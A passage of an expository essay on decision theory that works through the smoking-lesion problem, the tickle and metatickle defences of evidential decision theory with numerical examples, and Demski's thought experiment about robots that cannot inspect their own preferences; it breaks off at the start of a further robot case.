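# What Agents Learn from Their Own Choices and Preferences When Common Causes Are at Work

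## The question and the tools it needs

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure what will follow. It is usually concerned with what a choice causes. But a choice can also be evidence of something that was already true. For example, a man who keeps cancelling dinner with an old friend may begin to suspect that he no longer likes the friend. How much an agent can learn about itself this way, and whether what it learns should affect the choice, have long been disputed.

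Suppose a person who likes cigarettes learns that smoking is harmless, and that smokers get lung cancer more often only because a certain gene causes both the cancer and the liking for cigarettes. She knows that she likes them, which is already bad news because it is evidence that she carries the gene. Would choosing to smoke be further bad news? If so, is that a reason not to smoke?

The story has a real precedent. When the link between smoking and cancer became widely known in the 1950s, tobacco companies suggested that a genetic disposition caused both, as the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* recounts. Smoking does cause lung cancer, but philosophers kept the story for its structure, in which something earlier than the choice shapes what the agent wants, what it does, and some further fact that it cares about. This common cause could also be an upbringing, or a way of thinking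 that two people share. The agent's preferences and its choice are both evidence of the further fact, and the puzzle is whether they are evidence in the same way. A doctor who sees a stranger light a cigarette learns something about the stranger's genes, but it is much less clear that the smoker learns anything from her own choice, since she already knew her tastes.

### Taste, preference and choice

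A taste is what an agent likes or dislikes for its own sake, such as the pleasure of a cigarette. A preference is a ranking of options that depends on the agent's beliefs as well as its tastes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences treats them as subjective comparative evaluations, of the form "this agent prefers X to Y", and notes that whether someone prefers wood to bricks will depend on whether she wants to keep warm or build a shelter. Economists and philosophers have sometimes confused tastes and preferences. In a 2010 lecture at LSE, Daniel Hausman said it was a mistake to regard preferences as matters of taste, beyond rational assessment. He described them as comparisons that take into account everything relevant to value or choice.

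If the smoker came to believe that cigarettes cause cancer after all, she might well start to prefer abstaining, even though she would like the taste of tobacco as much as before. Her ranking of the options can also change while she deliberates. Her final preference is her ranking at the end of deliberation, and her choice is the option she settles on and carries out. The choice normally follows the final preference, though habit or a weak will can lead her to choose differently.

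The taste, the preference and the choice can each be evidence of the gene, meaning that learning about any of them should change someone's credence (degree of belief) that she has the gene. The taste is evidence because the gene causes it. The preference is less direct evidence, and it is noisier because it also depends on beliefs. If a man ranks smoking first because he thinks it settles the stomach, his preference is very little evidence about his genes. The choice is noisier still, because people also smoke for reasons such as a dare or a wish to get away from a party.

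A choice can be evidence for the agent as well as for observers, even when the agent already knows her own tastes. Suppose the gene weakened people's resolve but didn't affect how much they liked tobacco. Liking tobacco would then be no evidence of the gene, but two people with the same tastes and beliefs could still differ in whether they smoke, and the one who smoked would be more likely to carry it.

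### A barometer, air pressure and a storm

To say when one piece of evidence makes another redundant, one needs some probability theory. The conditional probability of a storm given a falling barometer is the share of falling-barometer cases in which a storm comes too:

P(storm | fall) = P(storm and fall) / P(fall)

The barometer is a standard example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997) credits to the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. A drop in air pressure makes the mercury fall and also brings on storms, but the mercury does not affect the weather. In an invented set of 1,000 days, the pressure drops on 200. The barometer falls on 90% of those days and on 10% of the others. Storms come on 60% of the days with a pressure drop and on 5% of the rest.

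| | Barometer falls, storm | Barometer falls, no storm | Barometer steady, storm | Barometer steady, no storm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure drops (200 days) | 108 | 72 | 12 | 8 |
| No drop (800 days) | 4 | 76 | 36 | 684 |

Storms come on 160 of the 1,000 days, so the probability of a storm is 16% before looking at anything. The barometer falls on 260 days, and 112 of those have a storm, so a falling barometer raises the probability to 43%. A steady barometer lowers it to about 6%. The barometer is therefore very good evidence about the weather for someone who can see only the barometer.

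Suppose she already knows that the pressure has dropped. The barometer also falls on 180 of these days, and 108 of them (60%) have a storm. It doesn't fall on the other 20, and 12 of them (60%) have a storm. On days without a pressure drop, the figure is 5% whether or not the barometer falls. So once she knows the pressure, the barometer reading doesn't change the probability of a storm. Hans Reichenbach, the philosopher of science who worked out this idea in a 1956 book, would say that the pressure *screens off* the barometer from the storm.

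According to Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle, when two events are correlated and neither causes the other, they have a common cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle* (2020) gives two conditions: the cause must make each event more probable, and the events must be independent of each other both when the cause is present and when it is absent. This independence is called screening off, and real common causes do not always produce it. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright imagined a factory whose process yields a useful chemical with probability 0.8 and releases a pollutant whenever, and only when, it yields the chemical. Someone who knows that the process has run can still infer the pollutant from the chemical, because the two occur together with probability 0.8, while independence would require 0.64. Clark Glymour objected that nobody has ever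 found such a factory. Screening off can also fail in more ordinary cases. Two events may have a second common cause, so they remain correlated even when the first is known. Or the cause may come in degrees, and recording it only as present or absent may be too coarse to make the events independent.

The smoker's case is more complicated because, unlike someone who can read the air pressure directly, she doesn't know whether she has the gene. She does know her taste, but whether it can do the screening depends on its place in the causal structure.

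The smoker's liking for smoking might be the middle link in a chain, where the gene causes the liking, the liking causes the smoking, and the gene affects smoking in no other way. Reichenbach saw that a middle link like this also screens off the first link from the last. The *Probabilistic Causation* entry uses the example of unprotected sex, which causes AIDS only through HIV infection. Among people who already have the virus, those who caught it through sex are no more likely to develop AIDS than those who caught it another way. If the smoker's case is a chain, and she knows her taste precisely enough, she learns nothing more about the gene from lighting up. The tickle defence, an argument that agents who know their own desires and beliefs learn nothing more from their choices, relies on this structure.

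The gene might instead produce the liking and the smoking separately, as in Reichenbach's story of a travelling theatre troupe. The leading man and the leading lady eat at the same restaurants, where the food is tainted on 10% of nights. Each actor falls ill with probability 0.8 if the food is tainted and 0.1 if it isn't. When the leading lady falls ill, the probability that the food was tainted rises from 10% to about 47%. When the leading man falls ill as well, it rises to about 88%. The gene corresponds to the tainted food, the liking to her illness and the smoking to his, so the choice to smoke is a second symptom that adds a good deal to the evidence for the gene.

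The plain correlation between smoking and cancer is compatible with both pictures. They differ on whether, among people who like cigarettes equally and hold the same beliefs about them, those who smoke carry the gene more often. The strength of the liking matters because, if a stronger craving is a stronger sign of the gene, someone who knows only that she likes cigarettes may still learn from her choice how much she likes them.

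### Two ways to value an option

Suppose the choice does turn out to be evidence. Should the agent care? Decision theorists divide over this.

Both camps rate an option by a weighted average. They list the states the world might be in, judge how good the option would be in each, and weight each judgement by a probability. Gibbard and Harper (1981), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, asked what would happen if one performed each act, and they distinguished two averages, V and U. Write D(A, S) for the desirability of doing A when the state is S. Evidential decision theory, whose classic statement is Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision* of 1965, weights each state by its probability *given that* the agent does A:

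V(A) = P(S₁ | A) · D(A, S₁) + … + P(Sₙ | A) · D(A, Sₙ)

Causal decision theory weights each state by the probability that it *would* obtain if the agent were to do A, here written A > S:

U(A) = P(A > S₁) · D(A, S₁) + … + P(A > Sₙ) · D(A, Sₙ)

Causal theorists have several versions of the second formula. David Lewis avoided conditionals by using full hypotheses about what does and does not depend on the agent's acts as his states, weighted by their plain probabilities. The versions agree wherever their background assumptions hold, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*. When the agent cannot influence a state at all, as with the gene, the state's causal weight is P(S) for every option.

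When an act and a state share a common cause, the state can be more probable given the act, which raises or lowers V. The weights in U stay the same because the act does not cause the state.

In *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a student puts her chance of passing an exam at 0.9 if she studies and 0.2 if she doesn't. She values passing without fun at 1, failing without fun at −8, passing with fun at 5 and failing with fun at −2. The expected value of studying is 0.9 · 1 + 0.1 · (−8) = 0.1, and that of not studying is 0.2 · 5 + 0.8 · (−2) = −0.6. Because studying causes her chances to improve, the causal weights are the same as the evidential ones, and she should study according to both causal and evidential decision theory.

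Suppose instead that the numbers are the same, but the exam measures an innate aptitude that no revision can improve, and students with the aptitude are the ones who tend to revise. V is still 0.1 for revising and −0.6 for skipping revision, so an evidential theorist still tells the student to revise. A causal theorist must use the same probability of passing for both options. Skipping revision is better by 4 if she is going to pass and by 6 if she is going to fail, so it is the better option whatever that probability is.

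The evidential advice looks like superstition to causal theorists. Lewis (1988), in *Causal decision theory*, called it "an irrational policy of managing the news" because the student arranges to receive a good sign about something she cannot change. Evidential theorists reply that conditional probability is far better understood than causation, a notion Bertrand Russell wanted to expel from philosophy altogether. They also find it odd that causal theorists must say a rational agent will sometimes pick the option it would be less glad to learn it was going to take. The dispute has remained unsettled for more than fifty years.

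An agent can settle whether its choice is evidence without accepting either theory. *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News* (2020) explains that, on orthodox causal theory, an act can inform the agent about things outside its control, but the agent should leave that information out when deciding. The probabilities in both formulas are the agent's own credences, which take into account whatever it already knows about itself. If the smoker's knowledge of her taste screens off her choice from the gene, then P(gene | smoke) equals P(gene) for her, and she should make the same choice under both theories even though a common cause is at work.

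### What to ask of each case

Much therefore depends on whether the common cause affects the agent's tastes, their beliefs, how they reason from these to a decision, or the act itself by a path that bypasses deliberation. A gene that makes tobacco pleasant and a gene that makes people impulsive could produce identical statistics on smoking and cancer, but a reflective smoker would have quite different things to learn in each case.

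What the agent knows about itself before choosing matters just as much. Most discussions assume that it can tell what its tastes are, or even how it ranks all the options, but an agent may know these things only roughly or not at all. An agent can also know its tastes without knowing what it will do. While it deliberates, it may have an act credence, which is its credence that it will take a given option. Someone quite certain of her tastes can still have a credence of 50% that she will light the cigarette.

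Let K be everything the agent knows about itself just before it chooses, and let F be the further fact it cares about. The choice A adds evidence about F if P(F | A and K) differs from P(F | K). The two can differ even when the agent fully knows its own tastes. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor has already filled a box or left it empty, according to its forecast of the agent's choice. Everyone knows that the agent wants more money, yet the choice can still be strong evidence of what is in the box.

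## A smoker who feels the craving

The tobacco companies wanted the genetic story to be true, while philosophers were interested in it as a believable version of Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick had presented in 1969. That problem involves an uncannily good predictor, so it is easier to dismiss than a medical case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats medical cases as realistic versions of the puzzle. In these cases, the agent does better by indulging in some pleasant behaviour whether or not she has a medical condition, but indulging is a sign that she has it.

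Cases like this seemed to refute evidential decision theory. Nozick had treated Newcomb's problem as a conflict between maximising expected utility and taking a *dominant* option, one that is better whatever the state of the world. Sobel (1986), in *Metatickles and Ratificationism*, traces a different reading to a letter that the philosopher Robert Stalnaker wrote to David Lewis in 1972. On Stalnaker's reading, which Gibbard and Harper developed, the conflict is between an evidential and a causal conception of utility. Most people conclude that evidential theory is wrong if it implies that a smoker should give up a harmless pleasure because giving it up would be a good sign. Some evidential theorists defend this advice. Supporters of the tickle defence argue that the advice doesn't follow from the theory, provided the smoker knows her own beliefs and desires.

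### The figures

Suppose half of all people carry the gene, and smoking itself does no harm. Suppose also that 90% of carriers and 10% of non-carriers crave cigarettes. Of the people with the craving, 80% smoke, as do 10% of those without it. Whether or not they smoke, 90% of carriers and 10% of non-carriers get cancer. For 1,000 people, the numbers are as follows.

| | People | Carry the gene | Get cancer | Cancer risk |
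|---|---|---|---|---|
| Craving, smokes | 400 | 360 | 328 | 82% |
| Craving, abstains | 100 | 90 | 82 | 82% |
| No craving, smokes | 50 | 5 | 9 | 18% |
| No craving, abstains | 450 | 45 | 81 | 18% |
| All smokers | 450 | 365 | 337 | 75% |
| All abstainers | 550 | 135 | 163 | 30% |

An insurer who knows only whether a customer smokes should put her risk of cancer at about 75% if she smokes and about 30% if she doesn't. But among people with the craving, smokers and abstainers get cancer equally often, and the same is true among people without it. The 45-point gap arises because 400 of the 450 smokers have the craving, compared with only 100 of the 550 abstainers.

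To see what this does to the two decision theories, let the pleasure of smoking be worth 10 and let cancer cost 100. Imagine a woman who knows the survey but has somehow failed to notice whether she has the craving. On evidential theory, her options are worth:

V(smoke) = 10 − 0.75 · 100 = −65

V(abstain) = 0 − 0.30 · 100 = −30

So she should abstain, by a wide margin. On causal theory, however, her risk is 50% whatever she does. Smoking is then worth −40 and abstaining −50, so she should smoke.

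Once she notices the craving, the evidential figures change:

V(smoke) = 10 − 0.82 · 100 = −72

V(abstain) = 0 − 0.82 · 100 = −82

Once she has noticed the craving, smoking is better than abstaining on both theories, by exactly the value of the pleasure. The craving is bad news, since it raises her risk from 50% to 82%, but abstaining won't lower that risk. The 30% risk for abstainers as a group doesn't apply to her, because most of them never had the craving.

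### The general result

Nothing here depends on the particular numbers. Let G be the proposition that the agent has the gene, A the act, and T a full description of the mental state through which the gene works. If the gene affects the act only through T, then among people in state T, carriers and non-carriers perform the act equally often:

P(A | G and T) = P(A | not-G and T)

In the example, both sides are 80% when T is the craving. Since P(A | T) is an average of these two probabilities, it must be equal to them as well. Bayes' theorem gives the probability of the gene once the agent takes the act into account:

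P(G | A and T) = P(A | G and T) · P(G | T) / P(A | T)

The first term on the top equals the term on the bottom, so they cancel:

P(G | A and T) = P(G | T)

If the gene makes no difference to how likely the act is among people in state T, the act can't be evidence about the gene among them. Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, gives essentially this derivation and adds that an agent who knows T already gives T a probability of 1. The act and the gene are therefore independent in her own credences.

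The result so far is only about the gene, but the smoker cares about cancer. Extending the result to cancer requires another assumption, that among people alike in both the gene and T, smokers and abstainers get cancer equally often. This holds in the example because the gene alone fixes the risk. It would fail if the gene worked like Cartwright's factory and produced the cancer exactly when it produced the smoking. The philosopher Ellery Eells, who gave the tickle defence its most thorough form, originally assumed that a common cause makes its effects independent of each other. *Common Causes and Decision Theory*, a later paper by Eells and Sober, defends evidential theory without that assumption.

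### Why the gene should have to work through the mind

The mathematics is trivial, so the dispute is over the premise that the gene affects smoking only through something the smoker knows about.

In *Rational Decision and Causality* (1982), Eells answers by assuming that a common cause leads a rational person to act by giving her beliefs and desires that make the act come out best when she evaluates her options. Huttegger (2023) quotes the passage in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*. The assumption is natural for a decision theorist, because on both evidential and causal theory, an agent's probabilities and desirabilities determine what she should do. If she follows either theory, a gene can change her decision only by changing her probabilities or desirabilities. For example, a gene might make nicotine more pleasant, which would give her a stronger reason to smoke.

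Eells also assumes that the agent *believes* this account of how the gene works. This matters because the probabilities in the formulas are her own credences. If the gene also affects her behaviour in some other way, but she has no reason to suspect this, she is still right, given what she believes, to treat her choice as no further evidence that she has the gene. Her choice can alarm her if she believes that the gene also moves people in mysterious ways, even if it actually works only through desire.

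The argument still has a gap, because a gene might affect how someone reasons from her beliefs and desires to a decision. According to Khan, Eells thought a rational agent would consider this influence negligible, since she would expect whatever made her rational, such as her training or genes, to overwhelm it. That seems reasonable for a gene that makes tobacco pleasant, but it is much less obvious in Newcomb's problem, where the predictor may be forecasting how the agent reasons.

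The word "tickle" comes from a version of Newcomb's problem. In Huttegger's account, the agent feels a tickle in the left little finger if the predictor has put the million in the box, and feels nothing otherwise. An agent who feels the tickle already knows the million is there, and learns nothing more about it by choosing. The smoker's craving is similar but weaker evidence of the gene, since one person in ten with the craving lacks it.

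But feeling the craving may not be enough. Suppose the gene makes people crave cigarettes and also makes them care less about what their families think. Two women have equally strong cravings, and only the one who doesn't mind her mother's disapproval smokes. Someone who knows only about the craving can still learn from the act, because among people with equal cravings, those who smoke are more likely to be indifferent to their families' opinions and so more likely to have the gene. Not minding a mother's disapproval doesn't come with a particular sensation, so the smoker can't detect it by attending to her bodily urges, and she needs to know the rest of her preferences too.

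This is why Eells relied on a *metatickle*, a proposition that describes the agent's beliefs and desires. It includes the craving, the indifference, the belief that smoking is harmless, and anything else that bears on the decision. If the gene influences a rational decision only through beliefs and desires, an agent who knows all of hers has accounted for every influence, including any she doesn't feel. Huttegger compares the metatickle to a sufficient statistic, which is a summary of data that preserves all the information in the data about a given question.

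Because it is more general, this defence requires the agent to know far more about herself. Most people can tell whether they want a cigarette, but very few could write down their full set of credences and desirabilities, even roughly. The defence shouldn't be expected to protect an agent that cannot inspect its own preferences. Sobel remarks that if it works at all, it may work only for highly rational agents, and Eells himself thought that a decision theory should be usable by less sophisticated ones.

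It is also unclear which beliefs and desires the metatickle should describe, since both can change as the agent thinks. Jeffrey, whose version of the defence did not mention common causes, said that what matters is the beliefs and desires she has at the end of deliberation, because she acts on those. Eells (1984), in *Metatickles and the dynamics of deliberation*, treated deliberation as a process that unfolds in time.

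### When the gene moves the hand

The causes of an action may not always pass through the agent's preferences. A smoker might weigh everything up, decide to abstain, and still find herself smoking ten minutes later. If carriers of the gene are especially prone to this, then smoking is evidence of the gene even for someone who knows all her own beliefs and desires.

We can see how much this matters by separating the decision (what she settles on) from the act (what she then does). Of the 500 people with the craving, 450 are carriers. Suppose that 80% of the carriers and 80% of the others decide to smoke, and that everyone who decides to smoke does. The other 90 carriers and 10 non-carriers decide to abstain. Now suppose the gene makes 60 of those 90 carriers smoke anyway. The smokers are then 420 carriers and 40 non-carriers, and 83% of them get cancer. The abstainers are 30 carriers and 10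 non-carriers, and 70% of them get cancer.

With the same values as before, smoking is worth about −73 on evidential theory and abstaining is worth −70, so the evidential advice is again to abstain. This time introspection can't change the advice, because the smoker already knows about the craving and everything else she wants. She doesn't know whether her action will match her decision.

Eells saw that decisions and acts could come apart. Armendt (1988), in *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory*, sets out the key ideas of his defence, one of which is that an agent facing a genuine decision problem must take her slips to be symmetric. Armendt proposes a precise condition, which for carriers in the smoking case says:

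P(smoke and decide to abstain | G and T) = P(abstain and decide to smoke | G and T)

A matching equation must hold for non-carriers. If 60 carriers slip into smoking and another 60 slip out of it, the totals are 360 smokers and 90 abstainers, just as if nobody had slipped. The act is then no better evidence of the gene than the decision was. In the example above, all 60 slips are in the same direction, so the condition fails.

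Eells and Sober argued that a rational agent should believe her slips are, if not symmetric, at least random in direction with respect to the outcome she cares about. If she thought her act would be forced to match the gene whatever she decided, there would be little point in applying standards of rational decision to her situation. They allowed that this could be a matter of degree. The more strongly the slips enforce the correlation, the worse evidential theory does, but the less the situation calls for a decision theory at all.

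Armendt was not persuaded, and judging by the numbers above, he seems to have been right. Of the 100 people who decide to abstain, 40 succeed. Few people would call it pointless to deliberate about a diet at those odds, yet the slips are already asymmetric enough to reverse the evidential advice. Armendt argues that slips can be asymmetric without making the act inevitable. Even if the usefulness of decision theory comes in degrees, he argues, evidential theory still fails in cases where decision theory is quite useful.

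Evidential theorists can also respond by evaluating decisions instead of acts. In the example, people with the gene and people without it are equally likely to decide to smoke, so the risk of cancer is 82% given either decision. Deciding to smoke is worth 10 − 82 = −72. Deciding to abstain is worth 6 − 82 = −76, because 60% of those who decide to abstain smoke anyway and get the pleasure. So the smoker should decide to smoke. This matches the causal answer, but it requires changing what the theory evaluates, and it works only if the gene doesn't affect the decision. The objection from impulse does show that a smoker who knows her own mind can still learn something by watching what she does. In this case, she learns it from whether she carried out her decision, since the decision itself was already screened off.

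### Knowing one's mind too well

Suppose there are no impulses of this kind, and the smoker reliably does what she most prefers. A different problem arises if T includes her final preference. Once she knows that her final preference is to smoke, and that she acts on her final preferences, she is already almost certain that she will smoke. It is then unclear what probability she should assign to having the gene given that she abstains.

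If the smoker is certain that she won't abstain, the ratio that gives this probability is 0/0, which is undefined. She can still calculate the value of smoking, but she has no value for abstaining to compare it with.

If she is only almost certain, the ratio exists, but it depends entirely on how she imagines she might fail to smoke. Suppose a million people have the craving and a final preference to smoke, and 900,000 of them are carriers. If one carrier in 10,000 and one non-carrier in 100 fail to follow through, 90 carriers and 1,000 non-carriers abstain, and only about 17% of these abstainers get cancer. Evidential theory would value abstaining at −17 and smoking at −72, so its advice would depend on the behavior of about one person in 900.

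One reply is that these slips are implausible. Jeffrey's examples of what might come between a decision and an act include death and a cerebral haemorrhage, and Sobel adds being hit by a truck. Accidents like these have nothing to do with a liking for tobacco. If only such accidents could stop the smoker, they will stop carriers and non-carriers equally often, and the risk given abstaining will stay at 82%. That seems right, although it is uncomfortable that a person's choice about smoking should depend on her beliefs about what might interrupt her.

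A better reply, I think many defenders would agree, is to evaluate the options earlier.

The proof requires only that T contain everything through which the gene affects the act, so T need not include a final preference. In the original example, T is the craving, and 20% of people with the craving abstain for reasons unrelated to the gene, such as a sore throat or a visiting aunt. A smoker who knows her tastes and beliefs but hasn't yet weighed them can give a sensible credence to both options. The risk of cancer is 82% given either option, and she can compare them without trouble.

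This works well for ordinary people, who often know what they like some time before they know what they will do, but less well for the highly sophisticated agent that the metatickle seemed to require. If she knows all her beliefs and desires and can calculate instantly, she can work out her final preference at once, and the period in which both options have a reasonable probability disappears. So the defence needs an agent who knows herself well enough for that knowledge to screen off her choice from the common cause, but who hasn't yet worked out what she will choose.

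Certainty about one's choice can also be mistaken for screening off. If P(A | T) = 1, then P(G | A and T) = P(G | T), however the gene works. The agent learns nothing about the gene when she acts, because she already drew any conclusions she would draw when she became certain that she would act.

Sobel's Popcorn Problem shows how this can go wrong. A cinema-goer badly wants popcorn but is nearly sure that the vendor has sold out. She believes that the word "popcorn" flashes on the screen, too fast for her to notice, when and only when there is some left. She also believes that she will go to buy popcorn if and only if this signal influences her. Going would therefore be a nearly certain sign that there is popcorn. Going is very good if there is popcorn and very bad if there isn't, so neither going nor staying is dominant.

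On evidential theory, going looks better at the start. Noticing this makes her confident that she will go, and therefore that there is popcorn. By the end of her deliberation she thinks there is popcorn whatever she does. Her act and the popcorn are now independent, as the tickle defence predicts, but her reasoning has led her to go to a stand that probably has no popcorn. Sobel concludes that independence is not enough to make evidential theory give the right answer when no option is dominant. *Defenses and conservative revisions of evidential decision theories (1988)* makes the same argument against the claim that ideal agents who attend to their metatickles would always agree.

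Tracing her inclination to her own calculations doesn't seem to give the cinema-goer a reason to stop treating it as a sign of popcorn, since Sobel describes her as nearly sure that only the signal could make her go. The smoker doesn't face this problem anyway. Smoking is better for her by 10 whether or not she is going to get cancer, so the size of the risk doesn't matter once it is the same for both options.

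### Whose statistics?

Most people in the survey smoke or abstain without thinking about genetics. The smoker in the story has seen the survey and is wondering what her choice would reveal, so it is unclear why she should expect to resemble them.

This is first of all a problem for those who use the case against evidential theory. They need her to believe that her risk is 75% if she smokes and 30% if she doesn't, but the survey supports those figures only for someone about whom nothing else is known. In 2018 the philosopher José Luis Bermúdez posed a general version of this challenge, which *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) quotes. He asked for a fully described decision problem and a convincing explanation of how a rational agent could come to have the conditional probabilities that make evidential and causal theory disagree.

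Neal takes up the challenge for Newcomb's problem. An agent's evidence includes private facts, such as having hated a course in decision theory, and facts about the deliberation itself, such as an initial leaning towards one box. Neal requires that none of this evidence change the agent's estimate of how likely the predictor is to be right, given the option chosen. The smoking case fails the corresponding test because the craving is a private fact, and learning of it raises an abstainer's estimated risk from 30% to 82%.

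But the same worry counts against the tickle defence. The smoker's figure of 82% also comes from the survey, as does the finding that carriers and non-carriers with the craving smoke equally often. Both might be different among people who have read the survey and thought hard about it. Suppose 500 such people have the craving, 450 of them carriers, and the prospect of bad news leads 20% of the carriers and 60% of the non-carriers to abstain. The 90 carriers and 30 non-carriers who abstain would have a cancer risk of 70%, compared with about 86% for those who smoke. The choice would again be evidence about cancer risk, even for people who know they have the craving.

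Defenders can reply that something must explain why carriers are harder to deter. If carriers have stronger cravings or mind bad news less, these are facts about their desires, and a full metatickle would include them. If carriers differ in how they reason or in their self-control, the metatickle won't include that difference and the defence fails.

Better data could in principle settle which of these is true. The participants in Neal's scenarios may have read a book on decision theory, and they get plenty of time to think, with pen and paper if they want. For a similar survey of smokers, researchers would recruit people who know about the gene, record their beliefs and desires in detail, and let them deliberate. They would then test whether carriers smoke more often than non-carriers who gave the same answers.

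Without such a survey, the smoker has to rely on her beliefs about how the gene works, which Eells's premise supplies. This is somewhat ironic, because part of the appeal of evidential theory was that it could do without causal notions. But an evidential theorist can consistently use causal beliefs to arrive at her probabilities, as she would use any other beliefs, as long as the formula for valuing an option mentions only the probabilities.

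## Robots that cannot read their own preferences

The smoker's defence depends on her knowing her own beliefs and desires. In *Causal Decision Theory* (1981), David Lewis was willing to accept that agents who know themselves fully never face the problem, but he objected that a theory of rational choice should also serve people who don't fully know their own minds. We can still ask what it is rational for such a person to do, and whether evidential theory would lead her to do it.

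This kind of ignorance may be common. In *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, from the same year, Lewis argued that anyone who is still deliberating has some of it, because someone who isn't yet sure what he will do must be unsure of his credences, his utilities (the values he puts on outcomes), or the standards of rationality he will follow.

The smoking case is a poor test of Lewis's objection because people with a craving usually notice it. Abram Demski points out another problem with the case in *Smoking Lesion Steelman* (2017). If everyone in the usual story follows evidential theory, and the theory advises them to abstain, carriers won't smoke more often than other people, so smoking won't be evidence of being a carrier. Demski wanted a case where the correlation comes from the agents' own decisions, so he invented one about robots.

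### The robots and the hunter

Each robot has two parts. Its "epistemic module" holds its beliefs about the world, and its "decision module" uses those beliefs and a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome, to pick the best action. The epistemic module can't inspect the utility function or watch the decision module at work, so the robot has no tickle to notice and can learn about its preferences only from what it does.

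A factory has made equal numbers of two types of robot. Smoke-lovers value smoking at +10, and the other robots value it at −1 because of the expense. Every robot values its own destruction at −100. A hunter has a list of the smoke-lovers' serial numbers and destroys every smoke-lover, whether or not it smokes. The robots know all this, but they can't see the list.

| | Destroyed | Spared |
|---|---|---|
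| Smoke-lover smokes | −90 | +10 |
| Smoke-lover abstains | −100 | 0 |
| Other robot smokes | −101 | −1 |
| Other robot abstains | −100 | 0 |

The common cause here is the taste for smoking, which inclines a robot to smoke and also puts it on the hunter's list. Demski admits that a robot that can't read its own preferences is badly designed. But he doesn't think it is an unrealistic extrapolation of the AI systems of the time, or a particularly bad model of one way people are ignorant of their own values.

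### What smoking reveals

Suppose every robot acts at random, say, once in 1,000 decisions. This gives both options a nonzero probability, so their evidential values are always defined.

If smoke-lovers smoked only on these random occasions, they would smoke as often as the other robots. Smoking would then be no evidence about a robot's type, and the risk of destruction would be 50% either way. An evidentialist smoke-lover would value smoking at 10 − 50 = −40 and abstaining at −50, so it would start to smoke. But if every smoke-lover smoked, almost every smoker would be a smoke-lover. The robot would then value smoking at about −90 and abstaining at about 0, so it would stop.

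The smoking rate therefore has to settle in between, at the point where smoke-lovers are indifferent. Say they smoke k times as often as the others. Since there are equal numbers of each type, the risk for a robot that smokes is:

P(destroyed | smoke) = k / (k + 1)

So few robots smoke that abstaining reveals almost nothing, and the risk for abstainers stays at about 50%. A smoke-lover's two options are then equally good when:

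10 − 100 · k / (k + 1) = −50

This gives k / (k + 1) = 0.6, so k = 1.5. With 100,000 robots of each type, 150 smoke-lovers and 100 others smoke. The hunter destroys 60% of the smokers and just under 50% of the abstainers. A smoke-lover values smoking at 10 − 60 = −50, the same as abstaining. The other robots value it at −61, so they smoke only at random. Demski suggests that a little noise in the robots' calculations could keep the smoke-lovers smoking at this slightly higher rate.

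A commenter on the post worked out the general case and checked it with a simulation. Let n be the fraction of robots that are smoke-lovers. If n is below 0.9, then k = 1 + 1/(9n − 10n²). If n is above 0.9, abstaining is such a weak sign of safety that smoke-lovers smoke with probability 10 − 9/n. For example, if 95% of the robots are smoke-lovers, about 53% of the smoke-lovers smoke, and smoking and abstaining are each worth −90 to them.

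The strength of the evidence here depends on how much the robots want to smoke, whereas in the smoking survey it was a fixed fact about the population. A pleasure worth 10 produces a 10-percentage-point gap in risk, which is just enough to cancel the pleasure. If smoking were worth 20 to a smoke-lover, the risk for smokers would rise to 70%, and the options would again be equally good.

### The cost of not knowing

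A smoke-lover that could read its own utility function would know that the hunter was going to destroy it. It would smoke, because it would value smoking at −90 and abstaining at −100. An evidentialist smoke-lover that cannot read its utility function abstains more than 99% of the time, and the hunter destroys it anyway.

A causal smoke-lover chooses correctly without self-knowledge. It uses a 50% risk for both options, so it values smoking at −40 and abstaining at −50, and smokes. Causal smoke-lovers therefore end up with −90, while evidentialist ones usually end up with −100. Lewis recounts that evidentialists, who do better in Newcomb's problem, taunt causal theorists with the question "if you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?", but causal theorists could ask them the same question about Demski's robots.

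Demski tentatively suggests that evidential and causal theory would recommend the same choices to ideal agents who could take into account everything that goes into their decisions. Other agents can be misled by correlations that fuller self-knowledge would screen off, and causal theory corrects this error by ignoring those correlations. If this is right, causal theory is partly a substitute for self-knowledge. But he accepts that the result may depend on the details of his robots, in which case the solution might be to design better ones.

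He also argues that letting the robots choose a policy as soon as they leave the factory wouldn't help, because they know no more about their tastes at that point. One commenter suggested that they might all agree to rewrite themselves as causal theorists. But a robot that is indifferent to smoking would worry that it was actually a smoke-lover and that its new self would smoke. It would rather write its present utility function into the new self, and doing so would be evidence of what that function was.

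### A mismatch in the calculation

A commenter on the post objects that the evidentialist robots calculate incorrectly. A smoke-lover treats its taste as unknown when it works out the probabilities, giving itself a 40% chance of not being a smoke-lover if it smokes. It then multiplies that 40% by +10, which is what smoking without being destroyed is worth to a smoke-lover. The commenter says the robot should instead use the other type's payoff, −1.

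If we correct this, every robot makes the same calculation. Smoking is worth 0.5 · (−90) + 0.5 · (−1) = −45.5 and abstaining is worth −50, so they all smoke. Smoking is no longer evidence about a robot's type, and evidential and causal theory give the same result.

The objection seems right about the arithmetic. The +10 belongs to a robot that likes smoking but isn't on the list, and there are no such robots. However, the correction also stops a robot's taste from influencing its choice, and the indifferent robots now buy cigarettes they don't want. Demski was asking about a taste that affects a decision without the agent knowing it. People seem to have such tastes. The man who keeps cancelling dinner with his old friend won't have averaged over the people he might be before he calls. So I think the objection shows that Demski's robots aren't ideal evidentialists, but it doesn't answer Lewis,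 who was asking about agents that fall short of the ideal.

### When causal theory does worse

The same commenter offers a case in which ignorance seems to hurt causal theorists instead. The robots no longer care whether they survive. A smoke-lover gains 10 from smoking, but then falls ill and loses 100 unless the hunter destroys it first. For the other robots, smoking is worth −100 whatever happens. Abstaining is worth 0 to every robot.

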